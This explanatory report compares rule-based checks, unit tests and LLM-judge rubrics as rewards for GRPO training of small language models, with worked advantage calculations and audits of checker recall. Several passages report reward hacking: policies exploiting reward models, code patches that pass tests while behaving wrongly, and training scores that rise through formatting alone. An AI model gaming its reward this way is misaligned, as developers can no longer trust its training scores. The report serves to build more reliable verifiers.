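# Rule-based rewards and LLM-judge rewards for training small language models with reinforcement learning: cost, recall and over-optimisation

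## How a reward trains a small language model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make higher-scoring answers more likely. This stage usually comes after the model has been trained on large amounts of text and then through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers that somebody has written. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

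The reward score for training a small model, meaning one of up to about 8 billion parameters (8B), can come from several sources. A program can check the answer, another language model can grade it, or training runs can reuse judgements that people or a stronger model supplied beforehand. These options differ in price and in the mistakes they make, and the training algorithm treats mistaken scores the same way as correct ones.

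### One step of training

The model being trained is called the policy. In each training step, the policy generates several complete responses to each prompt in a batch, with some randomness in word choice so that the responses differ. Each response is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. A verifier, which may be a program or a model, then scores every rollout, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

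The number alone gives no direction. A score of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so the algorithm needs a baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward the policy will probably earn. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network and uses the group's own average. As Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, points out, all the rollouts in a group answer the same question, so the comparison cancels out how hard the question was. The result is the advantage:

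A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

where r is the rollout's reward. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout receives the same advantage, and the update makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely. A clip limits how far one batch can move the policy. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1B policy with a clip range of 0.2. At that setting, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 20% more likely than when the policy wrote it. Many set-ups also penalise drift away from the starting model. The updated policy then writes the next batch of rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

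Suppose the policy answers an arithmetic question eight times and gets it right three times. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.775. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one rollout were correct, it would get +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each, so a correct rollout has more weight when correct rollouts are rare. A reward of 10 for a correct answer would give the same advantages as a reward of 1.

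If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 when all eight succeed, because every reward again equals the mean. In both cases, the group uses eight rollouts and eight verdicts but provides no training signal.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a group is unanimous, either all right or all wrong, as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's chance of answering the prompt correctly and G is the group size. For groups of eight, this is under 1% when p is 50% and 66% when p is 5%. Using the policy's average accuracy as p underestimates the share of unanimous groups, because prompts vary in difficulty and a policy often solves some every time and others never. In a run with a 9B policy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, average accuracy was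 about 25%, which gives an estimate of 32% unanimous groups at a group size of four. Nie and colleagues counted 69%, with 54.75% all wrong and 14.5% all right.

In the same 9B experiments, increasing the group size from four to eight raised final accuracy from 28.4% to 81.7%. The loss of signal comes from the group-mean baseline rather than from right-or-wrong rewards themselves. When Nie and colleagues gave every correct rollout +1 and every incorrect one −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did, groups of four reached 73.8%.

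### Where the reward can come from

For example, the policy might read an email from a dental practice and have to say when the appointment is. The right answer is 14 March at 3.30 pm.

A rule-based check is a program that assigns the reward without a language model. Here it might search the response for a date and a time, convert both to a standard form and compare them with a stored answer. It accepts "14 March, 15:30" but may well reject "half past three on the fourteenth" unless its author wrote it to handle that phrasing.

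A judge is a language model that grades the rollout, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. If the judge is given the email and the response and asked whether the response states the right date and time, it will probably accept "half past three on the fourteenth". It may also accept a fluent reply that names the wrong day. For tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a polite reply to the practice, the judge can use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria.

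In offline supervision, a person or a large model marks a few hundred responses to such emails as right or wrong before training starts. These marks cannot score new rollouts directly, because the policy keeps writing responses that nobody has marked, but they can be used to train a reward model, which takes in a response and outputs a score. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this with 500 responses that GPT-4o had labelled for about $2.43, and the resulting grader could be reused in later runs. The categories overlap, since the stored "14 March, 3.30 pm" in the rule-based check is also offline supervision. The important distinction in practice is between grading costs that are paid once and those that recur with every rollout.

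### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier produces a false negative when it rejects a correct response, and a false positive when it accepts an incorrect one. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. The counts below are an invented example with 100 rollouts, 40 of which are correct.

| Verifier | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected (false negatives) | Incorrect, accepted (false positives) | Incorrect, rejected | Recall | Precision |
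|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 34 | 6 | 1 | 59 | 34/40 = 85% | 34/35 = 97% |
| Judge | 38 | 2 | 9 | 51 | 38/40 = 95% | 38/47 = 81% |

The rule rejects more good answers and the judge accepts more bad ones, so neither verifier is simply better. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) combines the two error rates in Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for an uninformative one.

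A verifier's precision depends on how good the policy is as well as on the verifier. If the same judge scores 400 rollouts from a weaker policy that is right only 20 times, it accepts 95% of the correct ones, which is 19, and 15% of the 380 incorrect ones, which is 57. Its precision falls to 19/76, or 25%.

### From human rankings to rules

Learned rewards came first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a software agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and trained the agent on which clip people preferred. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. OpenAI's researchers applied the method to instruction-following in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, a 6B reward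 model learned to predict the rankings, and PPO trained the policies against its scores. The researchers already penalised drift from the starting model to limit over-optimisation, which is training that keeps raising the measured reward while true quality stalls or falls. When the policy exploits a specific flaw in the grader, this is usually called reward hacking.

GRPO also began with a learned reward model. *DeepSeekMath* used one to score its 7B policy, although a rule that checked final answers had produced that model's training labels. The term "verifiable rewards" dates from November 2024, when *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. It used PPO and roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction-following, and its 8B model rose from 84.3%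 to 87.6% on GSM8K.

Two months later *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the approach famous with a far larger model. It used two rule-based rewards for reasoning, one for a correct final answer or passing test cases and one for placing the reasoning between set tags. The DeepSeek team avoided neural reward models for reasoning because they had seen reward hacking with them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes compute. For helpfulness and safety, where no rule was available, the team kept reward models but used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

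This history led to the three usual arguments for rules, all of which need testing: rules cost almost nothing to run, they give the same response the same score every time, and a policy cannot easily game them. On cost, someone still has to write each rule and supply the answers it compares against. LLM judges can also give repeatable scores. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trained a 7B policy to check factual claims, achieved this with a 32B judge by switching off the randomness in its output and storing its verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes rules' resistance to gaming as a widespread assumption and collects evidence against it. The DeepSeek team's experience shows that policies can exploit learned reward models, but this is not evidence that they cannot exploit rules. Lambert and colleagues reported over-optimisation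 against their verifiable rewards. When they loosened the penalty on drift, average scores across their wider set of tests usually fell.

### What changes when the policy is small

A small policy takes little compute to train. All the training runs in Hou's 1B study, which used a rule as the reward, took about 100 GPU-hours in total. But an LLM judge does not get smaller when the policy does. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7B policy with a 27B judge, about sixteen times its size. *DecomposeRL* asked its judge several separate questions about each part of a rollout, or roughly a dozen calls for a rollout with three parts. A judge this large, or called this often, can easily cost more than everything else in the run.

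The mismatch also makes results harder to interpret. The 27B experiment used a single training seed, and its paper acknowledges that much of the benefit may come from a strong model teaching a weak one, rather than from the method of turning the strong model's verdicts into rewards.

The other difficulty is that a small model is rarely right on hard prompts. Hou measured a 1B base model at 0.08% on GSM8K with no worked examples in the prompt. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight are entirely wrong, and a run of 6,400 groups would yield only about 40 that the model could learn from. Three worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 18.3%, high enough that the model should be able to learn from about 80% of groups, and training from there more than doubled accuracy. With the bare question as the prompt, the starting rate was 0.23%, or about 0.6 correct rollouts in a batch of 256. Two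 runs that differed only in their random seed ended at 8.9% and 1.3%, depending largely on which few answers happened to be right early on.

Training does not improve a model that starts below some level of ability. In *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a 135M model solved 24 of 1,319 GSM8K problems before training. After GRPO with an exact-answer reward it solved 21, and in a second run with longer responses it solved 16. Chance could account for drops of that size, but there is no sign of improvement. Small size does not fully explain these failures. In *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026), GRPO failed completely from a cold start with a 0.6B policy, and an 8B policy also scored zero. In all these cases, the model rarely or never succeeded at the start. Rad and colleagues analyse the limiting case, in which a prompt that the policy never solves stays unsolved because the update has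 no correct rollout to reinforce.

False positives also do more damage when correct responses are rare. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, a perfect verifier would reject them all and the group would do no harm. The invented judge from the table accepts 15% of incorrect responses, so if its errors are independent, it accepts at least one of the eight about 73% of the time, compared with about 13% for the invented rule. When it accepts exactly one, that wrong answer receives an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

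## Writing a rule-based check and measuring what it misses

The error rates in the dental-appointment example were invented, but developers can measure those of a real check before training starts. A check can wrongly reject a correct answer when finding it in the response, converting it to a standard form, or comparing it with the reference answer.

### Extracting the answer

A response to a maths problem usually contains several lines of working, so the program needs a rule for finding the answer. It can look inside tags that the prompt asked for, or inside a `\boxed{}` command in LaTeX, the typesetting language that models commonly use for mathematics. It can also take the last number in the response, or accept any response that contains the reference number anywhere.

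These rules make very different mistakes. The table below covers 500 responses by Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to GSM8K problems. The prompt asked the model to put its answer in tags. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each response to find its final answer. In an earlier trial, it agreed with a person on 48 of 50 labels.

| Extraction rule | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Incorrect, accepted | Recall | Precision |
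|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number inside answer tags | 44 | 96 | 2 | 31% | 96% |
| Last number in the response | 128 | 12 | 5 | 91% | 96% |
| Reference number anywhere | 135 | 5 | 57 | 96% | 70% |

The tag rule misses more than two-thirds of the correct answers because the untrained model often leaves the tags out. Searching the whole response accepts 57 wrong answers, since the right number can appear in the working of a response that gives a different final answer. Taking the last number works best of these rules here, but it fails when a response closes with a sentence such as "so Mike pays $3 every 7 days", because it takes the 7.

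A check can also try several rules in turn. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, took the last box in each response. If there was no box, Xin looked for the phrase "answer is", and if that was missing too, used the last line that was not empty. Extraction is worth this care because the method can change the scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a shift of up to 10 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, from the extraction method alone.

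### Normalising and comparing

Normalisation removes meaningless differences between answers, such as extra spaces, a final full stop, or the choice between `\dfrac` and `\frac`, two LaTeX commands for the same fraction. The program can then compare the two answers as strings, as numbers within some tolerance, or as symbolic expressions. For the symbolic comparison, a library such as SymPy converts both answers into expressions and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero. A cascade runs these comparisons from the simplest to the most flexible and accepts the answer at the first match.

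The next table follows five pairs of equivalent answers through a plain cascade, with no special rules for units or angles.

| Reference | Policy's answer | As strings | As numbers | By symbolic algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | No match | Match | Match |
| x + 1 | 1 + x | No match | Not numbers | Match |
| C(n, 4) | n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 | No match | Not numbers | Match only if the parser knows the binomial symbol |
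| π/4 | 45° | No match | 0.785 against 45 | No match |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | No match | 3 against 180 | No match |

A check fails to match 1/2 with 0.5 only if it stops at comparing strings or cannot read a fraction as a number. Matching "3 hours" with "180 minutes" is harder. If normalisation strips the units, the program compares 3 with 180 and rejects a correct answer, and it also wrongly matches "3 minutes" with "3 hours". If normalisation keeps the units, the algebra library treats "hours" and "minutes" as unrelated symbols. Whoever writes the check can add a conversion rule for time, but lengths, currencies and angles need their own rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives π/4 and 45° as a real case where a rule rejected a correct answer. The two are equal only because the question asks for an angle, and the check does not use the question.

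Numeric tolerance can also let wrong answers through. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a cascade that accepted any number within one part in 10,000 of the reference. If the reference is 10,000, the answer 10,001 passes because it is off by exactly that much. The cascade rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one it could read when the reference was 10,000 or more. Comparing whole numbers exactly and keeping the tolerance for decimals would remove this error.

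### Measuring precision and recall

The measurement should use the policy's own responses to the training prompts, sampled with the same settings as in training, because another model will phrase its answers differently. The person who wrote the check runs it on these responses and has a stronger model label each one correct or incorrect, given the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer. A person then labels some of the same responses to measure how reliable the stronger model's labels are.

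The stronger model does not have to label everything. If the check accepts A responses and rejects R, and labelled samples show that a share a of the accepted ones and a share m of the rejected ones are correct, then precision is a and

recall = aA / (aA + mR)

Suppose a check accepts 300 of 1,000 rollouts and rejects 700, and labelled samples show that 99% of the accepted responses (a) and 5% of the rejected ones (m) are correct. Then the check accepted an estimated 297 correct answers and rejected 35, so its recall is 297/332, or 89%. With a rule-based check, most of the labelling effort should go to the rejected responses, because most of the errors are usually there.

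Measuring recall takes more responses when the policy is weak, because only correct responses count. The standard error of a recall r measured on n correct responses is √(r(1 − r)/n). With 200 correct responses and a recall of 90%, this is about 2 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 94%. Hou's 1B model, which got 18.3% of GSM8K right with worked examples in the prompt, would need about 1,100 responses to produce 200 correct ones. For precision, finding no errors in 300 accepted responses is still consistent with about 1% of accepted responses being wrong.

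These figures assume independent errors, so sampling many prompts once each is better than sampling a few prompts many times. In groups of eight rollouts from a 1.5B policy, Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between the check's errors on the same prompt. By the standard correction for clustered samples, eight such rollouts give about as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones.

### How much maths checkers reject

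Huang and colleagues ran this kind of audit on three widely used maths checkers. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four training sets, collected 8,000 responses from models with 7B and 32B parameters, and had GPT-4o label the responses. Two people also labelled 1,000 examples, including 200 from a fifth set on general science. Their agreement with GPT-4o, corrected for chance, was 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

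The detailed results are for responses from a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which writes long reasoning before its answer. On the maths sets, precision was about 99% or higher for every checker. Recall varied much more:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mainly string matching) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
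| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The paper's introduction gives an average recall of 86% for rule-based checkers, but this is therefore the figure for the string matcher alone. On maths, the two checkers that parse LaTeX miss about half as many correct answers as the string matcher does. None of these checkers is adequate for general science, where answers vary more in form and even the best checker rejects 42% of correct answers.

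Recall also fell as the generating model got stronger. For Math-Verify it averaged 0.92 on the two models that write long reasoning, well below its recall on the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving harder questions, whose answers are more complicated to write down. The comparison is between different models, not stages of one training run, but it suggests that recall measured on a small policy before training may overstate recall on the same policy later. Measuring again near the end of training would show whether it has fallen.

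*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked only at rejections. A 7B model answered each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math four times. The researchers kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer and that Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, had marked wrong. Two language models then regraded these, and a response counted as correct only if both judged it correct. Of the rejected responses, 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual review of 200 of them found one mistake. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out correct answers that only one model recognised.

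The 38.5% reported in *TinyV* is the share of rejected responses that were correct, although the abstract describes it as over 38% of model responses. It does not mean that the checker's recall is 61.5%, because recall also depends on how many responses the checker accepts. If a checker accepts 700 of 1,000 responses, all of them correct, and 38.5% of the other 300 are also correct, its recall is 86%. If it accepts only 100, all of them correct, and 38.5% of the other 900 are also correct, its recall is 22%. The same share of wrongly rejected answers therefore lowers recall more on hard problems, where the policy is rarely right and the checker accepts few responses. When Xu and colleagues trained a 7B policy on 5,000 problems selected for difficulty, on average about 20% of all rollouts were correct but rejected.

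The most common cause was ordinary language in one of the two answers. For example, the reference might be "any odd number of participants" and the response "odd", or the reference might list 16, 3, 1, 1 where the response has w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1. Formatting differences, such as spacing and missing units, came second, and notation differences, such as the interval (−∞, −5) against the inequality k < −5, came third. Whether some of the taxonomy's examples are equivalent depends on how strict the marker is. The taxonomy treats 85.71 as equivalent to 600/7, and 1.3% as equivalent to 1.27%, which many teachers would mark wrong. The rounding policy changes the recall, so anyone repeating the audit needs to settle it first.

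A project can avoid many of these cases by training only on problems with plain numerical answers, though this may narrow what the policy learns. Xu and colleagues trained 7B policies on different problems, using the same rule as the reward. On a benchmark of answers that are hard to verify, the policy trained on problems with plain numerical answers scored 53.0%, while one trained on harder-to-check Big-Math problems scored 58.6%. Half of that benchmark comes from Big-Math, which favours the policy trained on Big-Math. A project can instead pass rejected answers to a judge, which recovers some of them but takes extra compute.

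### How much the configuration matters

Xin measured false negatives without a grader by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. If the check rejects one of these rewrites, that is a false negative. The audit used 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and 43 kinds of rewrite, some of which deliberately changed the meaning to test for false positives.

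Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites. The two lowest rates came from one library, Math-Verify, which accepted 79.9% when set to read LaTeX and 53.8% when set to read plain expressions. These two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites, partly because the comparison included LaTeX fractions and other forms that the plain setting is not meant to read. The acceptance rates, however, count only the forms that each checker is meant to handle, so the rejections are real failures.

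Most of the failures came from trivial differences in formatting. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the errors in the LaTeX setting, which accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Switching between fractions and decimals was a smaller problem, although the string normaliser from DeepSeekMath rejected 25.4% of those rewrites. The SymPy cascade crashed, timed out or could not parse the answer on 12.7% of equivalent rewrites, but gave the right verdict on the rest. If the training program turns a missing verdict into a reward of 0, the policy receives a false negative, so whoever writes the check should count these cases separately.

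Real responses contain full stops and line breaks less often than a list of test rewrites does. On about 200,000 rollouts from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Xin compared exact string matching with three progressively more flexible checks, all using the same extraction. The average reward rose from 0.247 with exact matching to 0.263 with the most flexible check, so exact matching lost about 6% of the reward. Switching between any two of the checks reversed the sign of an advantage in fewer than 1% of groups. These are not the four checkers used in the audit of rewrites, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, for a small model that mostly gives clean boxed answers, the spread from 53.8% to 95.2% probably overstates how much the configuration changes training.

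The differences are larger for particular kinds of answer. People labelled 5,556 of these responses, deliberately including many on which the checks disagreed. Exact matching gave the right verdict on 75.9% and normalised string matching on 89.5%. For answers with units, each string method was right only 60.3% of the time, whereas a numeric comparison was right every time. For fractions, normalisation alone raised accuracy from 72.0% to 95.3%. The best first step in improving a check is therefore to count the answer types in the training set. The exact percentages should be read with some caution, because the two annotators agreed on all 200 responses they both labelled, which Xin calls higher than expected for a task with ambiguous cases.

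Better parsing doesn't help when the reference answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report wrong references for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. A stronger grader that sees the question can sometimes expose such errors, and the two graders in *TinyV* found three wrong references during the manual review.

### Unit tests usually err the other way

For programming tasks, the check runs the policy's program on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Two correct programs can be written very differently and both pass, so equivalent forms are mostly not a problem. But tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass every test.

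*CodeContests+* (2025) describes how to test a test suite the way you would test an answer checker, by running it on up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each problem. The tests are usually faulty if correct programs fail, and usually cover too little if incorrect programs pass. The results below come from two measurements of the tests in CodeContests, a widely used set of competition problems.

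| Measurement | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *CodeHacker* (2026) | 99.0% | 23.7% |
| *CodeContests-O* (2026) | 85.2% | 18.5% |

*CodeHacker* first removed test inputs that violated the problem's constraints, which may explain why so few correct programs failed in its measurement. About a fifth of the wrong programs passed in both cases. For a policy that solves 10% of its problems, the rates in the first row would give a precision of only 32%. However, the wrong programs in these sets are competition submissions, and a small model's mistakes may be easier to catch.

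Zhang (2026) measured the problem while training a 1.5B policy in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The tasks came from MBPP, which contains short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, supplied about 105 further tests per task. Rewards from the original tests were inflated by 8.37 points, yet after 400 steps the policy trained on them was only 0.20 points behind one trained on the extended tests. Zhang also inspected all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. Only 47.57% were wrong, and the rest reflected problems with the test suites, so even a longer test suite is not a perfect check of correctness.

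The same experiment suggests a check that takes little compute and can be run before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Each task's count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives the task produced in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of these false positives.

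Using a language model to write missing tests can make a check that accepted wrong programs reject correct ones. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), the reference solution failed 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to close such gaps. Running each new test on a known correct program catches this before the test becomes part of the reward. The number of gaps found also depends on the model used to search for them. In the same audit, Claude Sonnet 4 found patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference in 22.4% of 49 software-repair tasks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%.

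### Rewards for format, and what they teach

A correct answer outside the expected tags may get no reward, so some projects, including DeepSeek-R1, add a separate reward for format. Small models learn the format quickly. The table shows three GRPO runs with the same 0.5B model on 100 GSM8K problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Each cell gives the values before and after training.

| Reward | Responses with answer tags | Accuracy, taking the last number |
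|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 43.8% → 100% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
| Reference number anywhere in the response | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
| 0.7 for the number plus 0.3 for tags | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

With a reward for tags only, 97% of responses had them after 20 steps. Almost every rollout in a group then earned the same reward, which left little training signal, and none of it favoured correct answers. With a reward for accuracy only, the policy gradually stopped using tags because they earned nothing. Only the combined reward improved both tag use and accuracy.

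The weights in a combined reward protect accuracy less than they appear to. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and two have the tags. Those two earn 0.3 and the others 0, but GRPO's advantages do not depend on the scale of the reward, so each tagged rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if tags were worth 1. A small policy produces many such groups on hard problems, and it can learn only the format from them.

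An extraction rule can implicitly reward formatting. In another run, the 0.5B policy earned a reward only for a correct number inside the tags. Measured accuracy rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, while the share of responses with tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. If the proportion of tagged responses that were correct had stayed at its initial 24% (10.0/41.7), the extra tags alone would have raised measured accuracy to 21.3%, accounting for about two-thirds of the gain.

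Training produced almost no improvement when the grading did not depend on the extraction rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded one response from each model to each of the same 50 test problems, this time sampled without randomness. The untrained model got 23 right, and the policy trained with the tag reward got 24. The policy rewarded for a correct last number got 16, even though that extraction rule was the most accurate in the earlier comparison. One training seed and 50 problems are too few to rank the three rules as rewards, but the results show that a training score can rise mostly because of how it is measured.

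Larger models can show a similar gap between reward and accuracy. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained 1.5B, 4B and 7B models on GSM8K with rewards designed to give more frequent feedback. The 7B model earned the highest reward, but the 1.5B model had the highest accuracy. Logging correctness and format separately, and scoring test answers with a different extraction rule from the one in the reward, makes such a gap visible during training.

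## Setting up a language model as the judge

A language model judge can accept a time written as "half past three on the fourteenth" without a rule for that phrasing. The developer still has to decide what input the judge gets, what it returns and how a program turns that output into a reward. These choices can change the trained policy even when the judge model stays the same.

### Forms of judge

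| Form | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference | Question, reference answer, response | Match or no match |
| Rubric | Question, response, one or more criteria | A verdict on each criterion, which a program combines into a reward |
| Single score | Question and response, sometimes a rubric | One number, such as 1 to 10 |
| Step scoring | Question and a solution divided into steps | One score for each step |

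Comparison with a reference is the closest to a rule-based check, because it needs the same stored answers and replaces only the parsing and matching. For a rubric, someone has to write the criteria, often separately for every prompt. A single score needs neither a reference nor a rubric, so it is the easiest to set up, but the judge has to work out what a good response would be. Step scores usually come from a process reward model, which is trained to rate each step of a solution given the question and the earlier steps. In any of these forms, a program can read the score from the judge's internal activations instead of its written output.

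### From a rubric to a reward

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, use a common formula for the rubric reward:

r = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and zₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as true and 0 if not. The lower sum includes only the positive weights, so a response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1. The table applies the formula to an invented reply to the dental practice.

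| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the appointment on 14 March at 3.30 pm | 5 | True | 5 |
| Answers the practice's question about allergies | 3 | False | 0 |
| Is polite | 2 | True | 2 |
| Invents a detail about the patient | −4 | True | −4 |

The reward is (5 + 0 + 2 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.3. Without the invented detail it would be 0.7, and a reply that only invented a detail would score −0.4.

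A judge can easily misapply negative criteria, because "true" means that the response has the fault. A judge that took "true" to mean "good" would penalise the best replies. Zhang and colleagues' prompt includes worked examples to prevent this. In one, the criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information", the response is accurate, and the correct answer is "false".

The wording of the criterion can cause the same error. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its data format with the criterion "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions" at a weight of −2. If the judge reads this literally, a safe response meets the criterion and loses two points. The paper's program also counts a criterion as not met if the judge's output is still unreadable after three retries,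 so the response gets no credit on a positively weighted criterion and no penalty on a negatively weighted one.

The prompt should also match the kind of grading the judge does. Ahmadi and colleagues graded one criterion per call, but used a prompt written for comparing answers. Under that prompt, the judge must extract a final answer from the response and compare it with the "correct answer", but the field for the correct answer contains the criterion. A criterion such as "Mentions red-flag symptoms" is not an answer that a response could match, so it is unclear how the judge should grade the response.

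### Pass/fail rewards and partial credit

A program could instead score the rubric as pass or fail, rewarding only responses that meet every positive criterion and no negative one. Ahmadi and colleagues tested this on stored verdicts from training a 14B policy, which is above this report's size limit. Only 21 of 6,000 rollouts (0.35%) would have received a reward. Rollouts with 92% of the available positive points would have received nothing. Giving partial credit for the same verdicts produced a reward above zero for 62.2% of rollouts.

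The rollouts came in 1,000 groups of six, and the 21 passes fell in at most 21 of those groups. In at least 97.9% of groups, every pass/fail reward would have been 0, so GRPO would have had no training signal. A smaller policy would probably pass even less often.

Partial credit alone did not produce a large improvement. On 500 heart-related questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the 14B model scored 36.2% before reinforcement learning. Training raised its score to 39.6% with a normalised weighted sum of criteria and to 41.2% with a single overall score. With two rewards that Ahmadi and colleagues designed, it reached 50.2% and 49.8%.

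They attribute the gap partly to a bonus for prompts with longer rubrics. But GRPO should cancel that bonus, because the rollouts in a group share one rubric and the bonus multiplies their rewards by the same number. The reward that reached 49.8% had no such bonus, and its correlation with the share of positive points earned was 0.975. Both better policies also wrote longer responses, and the model that judged them in training also graded the test. The cause of the extra ten points is therefore unclear.

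### How to ask for the verdict

Zhang and colleagues compared ways of prompting the judge while training two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with groups of eight rollouts. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B. In the baseline, the judge received one criterion per call, wrote a critique and then answered true or false. Each experiment changed one of these features.

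A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on two medical and two scientific test sets. Two policies, two judges and four test sets give 16 comparisons for each change. The table shows the average score over the four test sets, out of 100. A difference counts as clear if it is larger than the sum of the two standard deviations across repeated runs, which is a rough guide and not a significance test.

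| Judge set-up | 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 1.5B policy, 20B judge | 1.7B policy, 3B judge | 1.7B policy, 20B judge | Clear gains | Clear losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set-up | 27.0 | 28.9 | 41.2 | 41.5 | | |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 40.7 | 42.6 | 4 | 1 |
| Verdict, then critique | 29.7 | 28.6 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 5 | 1 |
| Verdict only | 28.6 | 28.5 | 41.2 | 41.5 | 1 | 1 |
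| All criteria in one call | 25.5 | 28.1 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 0 | 6 |

Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, with the 1.5B policy and the 3B judge, switching to ratings raised the ResearchQA score from 37.1 to 40.0, but the standard deviation with ratings was 7.1.

Asking for the verdict before the critique raised scores by 1.8 points on average with the 3B judge but made almost no average difference with the 20B judge. The largest gain was on RaR-Science, another set of science questions, where the 1.5B policy's score rose from 30.2 to 34.6 (standard deviations 0.3 and 0.2). Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict to match it.

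A critique written after the verdict cannot change it, because a language model generates its output in order. The two verdict-first set-ups therefore differ only in what the prompt asks for, so the one-point gap between them with the 3B judge must come from the wording or from chance. It should also be possible to ask for both a verdict and a critique but stop the output after the verdict, which would reduce the computation per call.

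Ratings from 0 to 10 added 1.1 points on average with the 20B judge and 0.4 with the 3B judge. The rating prompt also lists the score before the explanation, whereas the starting prompt lists the explanation first, so this experiment may have changed both the scale and the order. Order made little difference to the 20B judge, so its gain probably comes from the finer scale. For the 3B judge, a true/false verdict followed by a critique gave better policies than ratings did.

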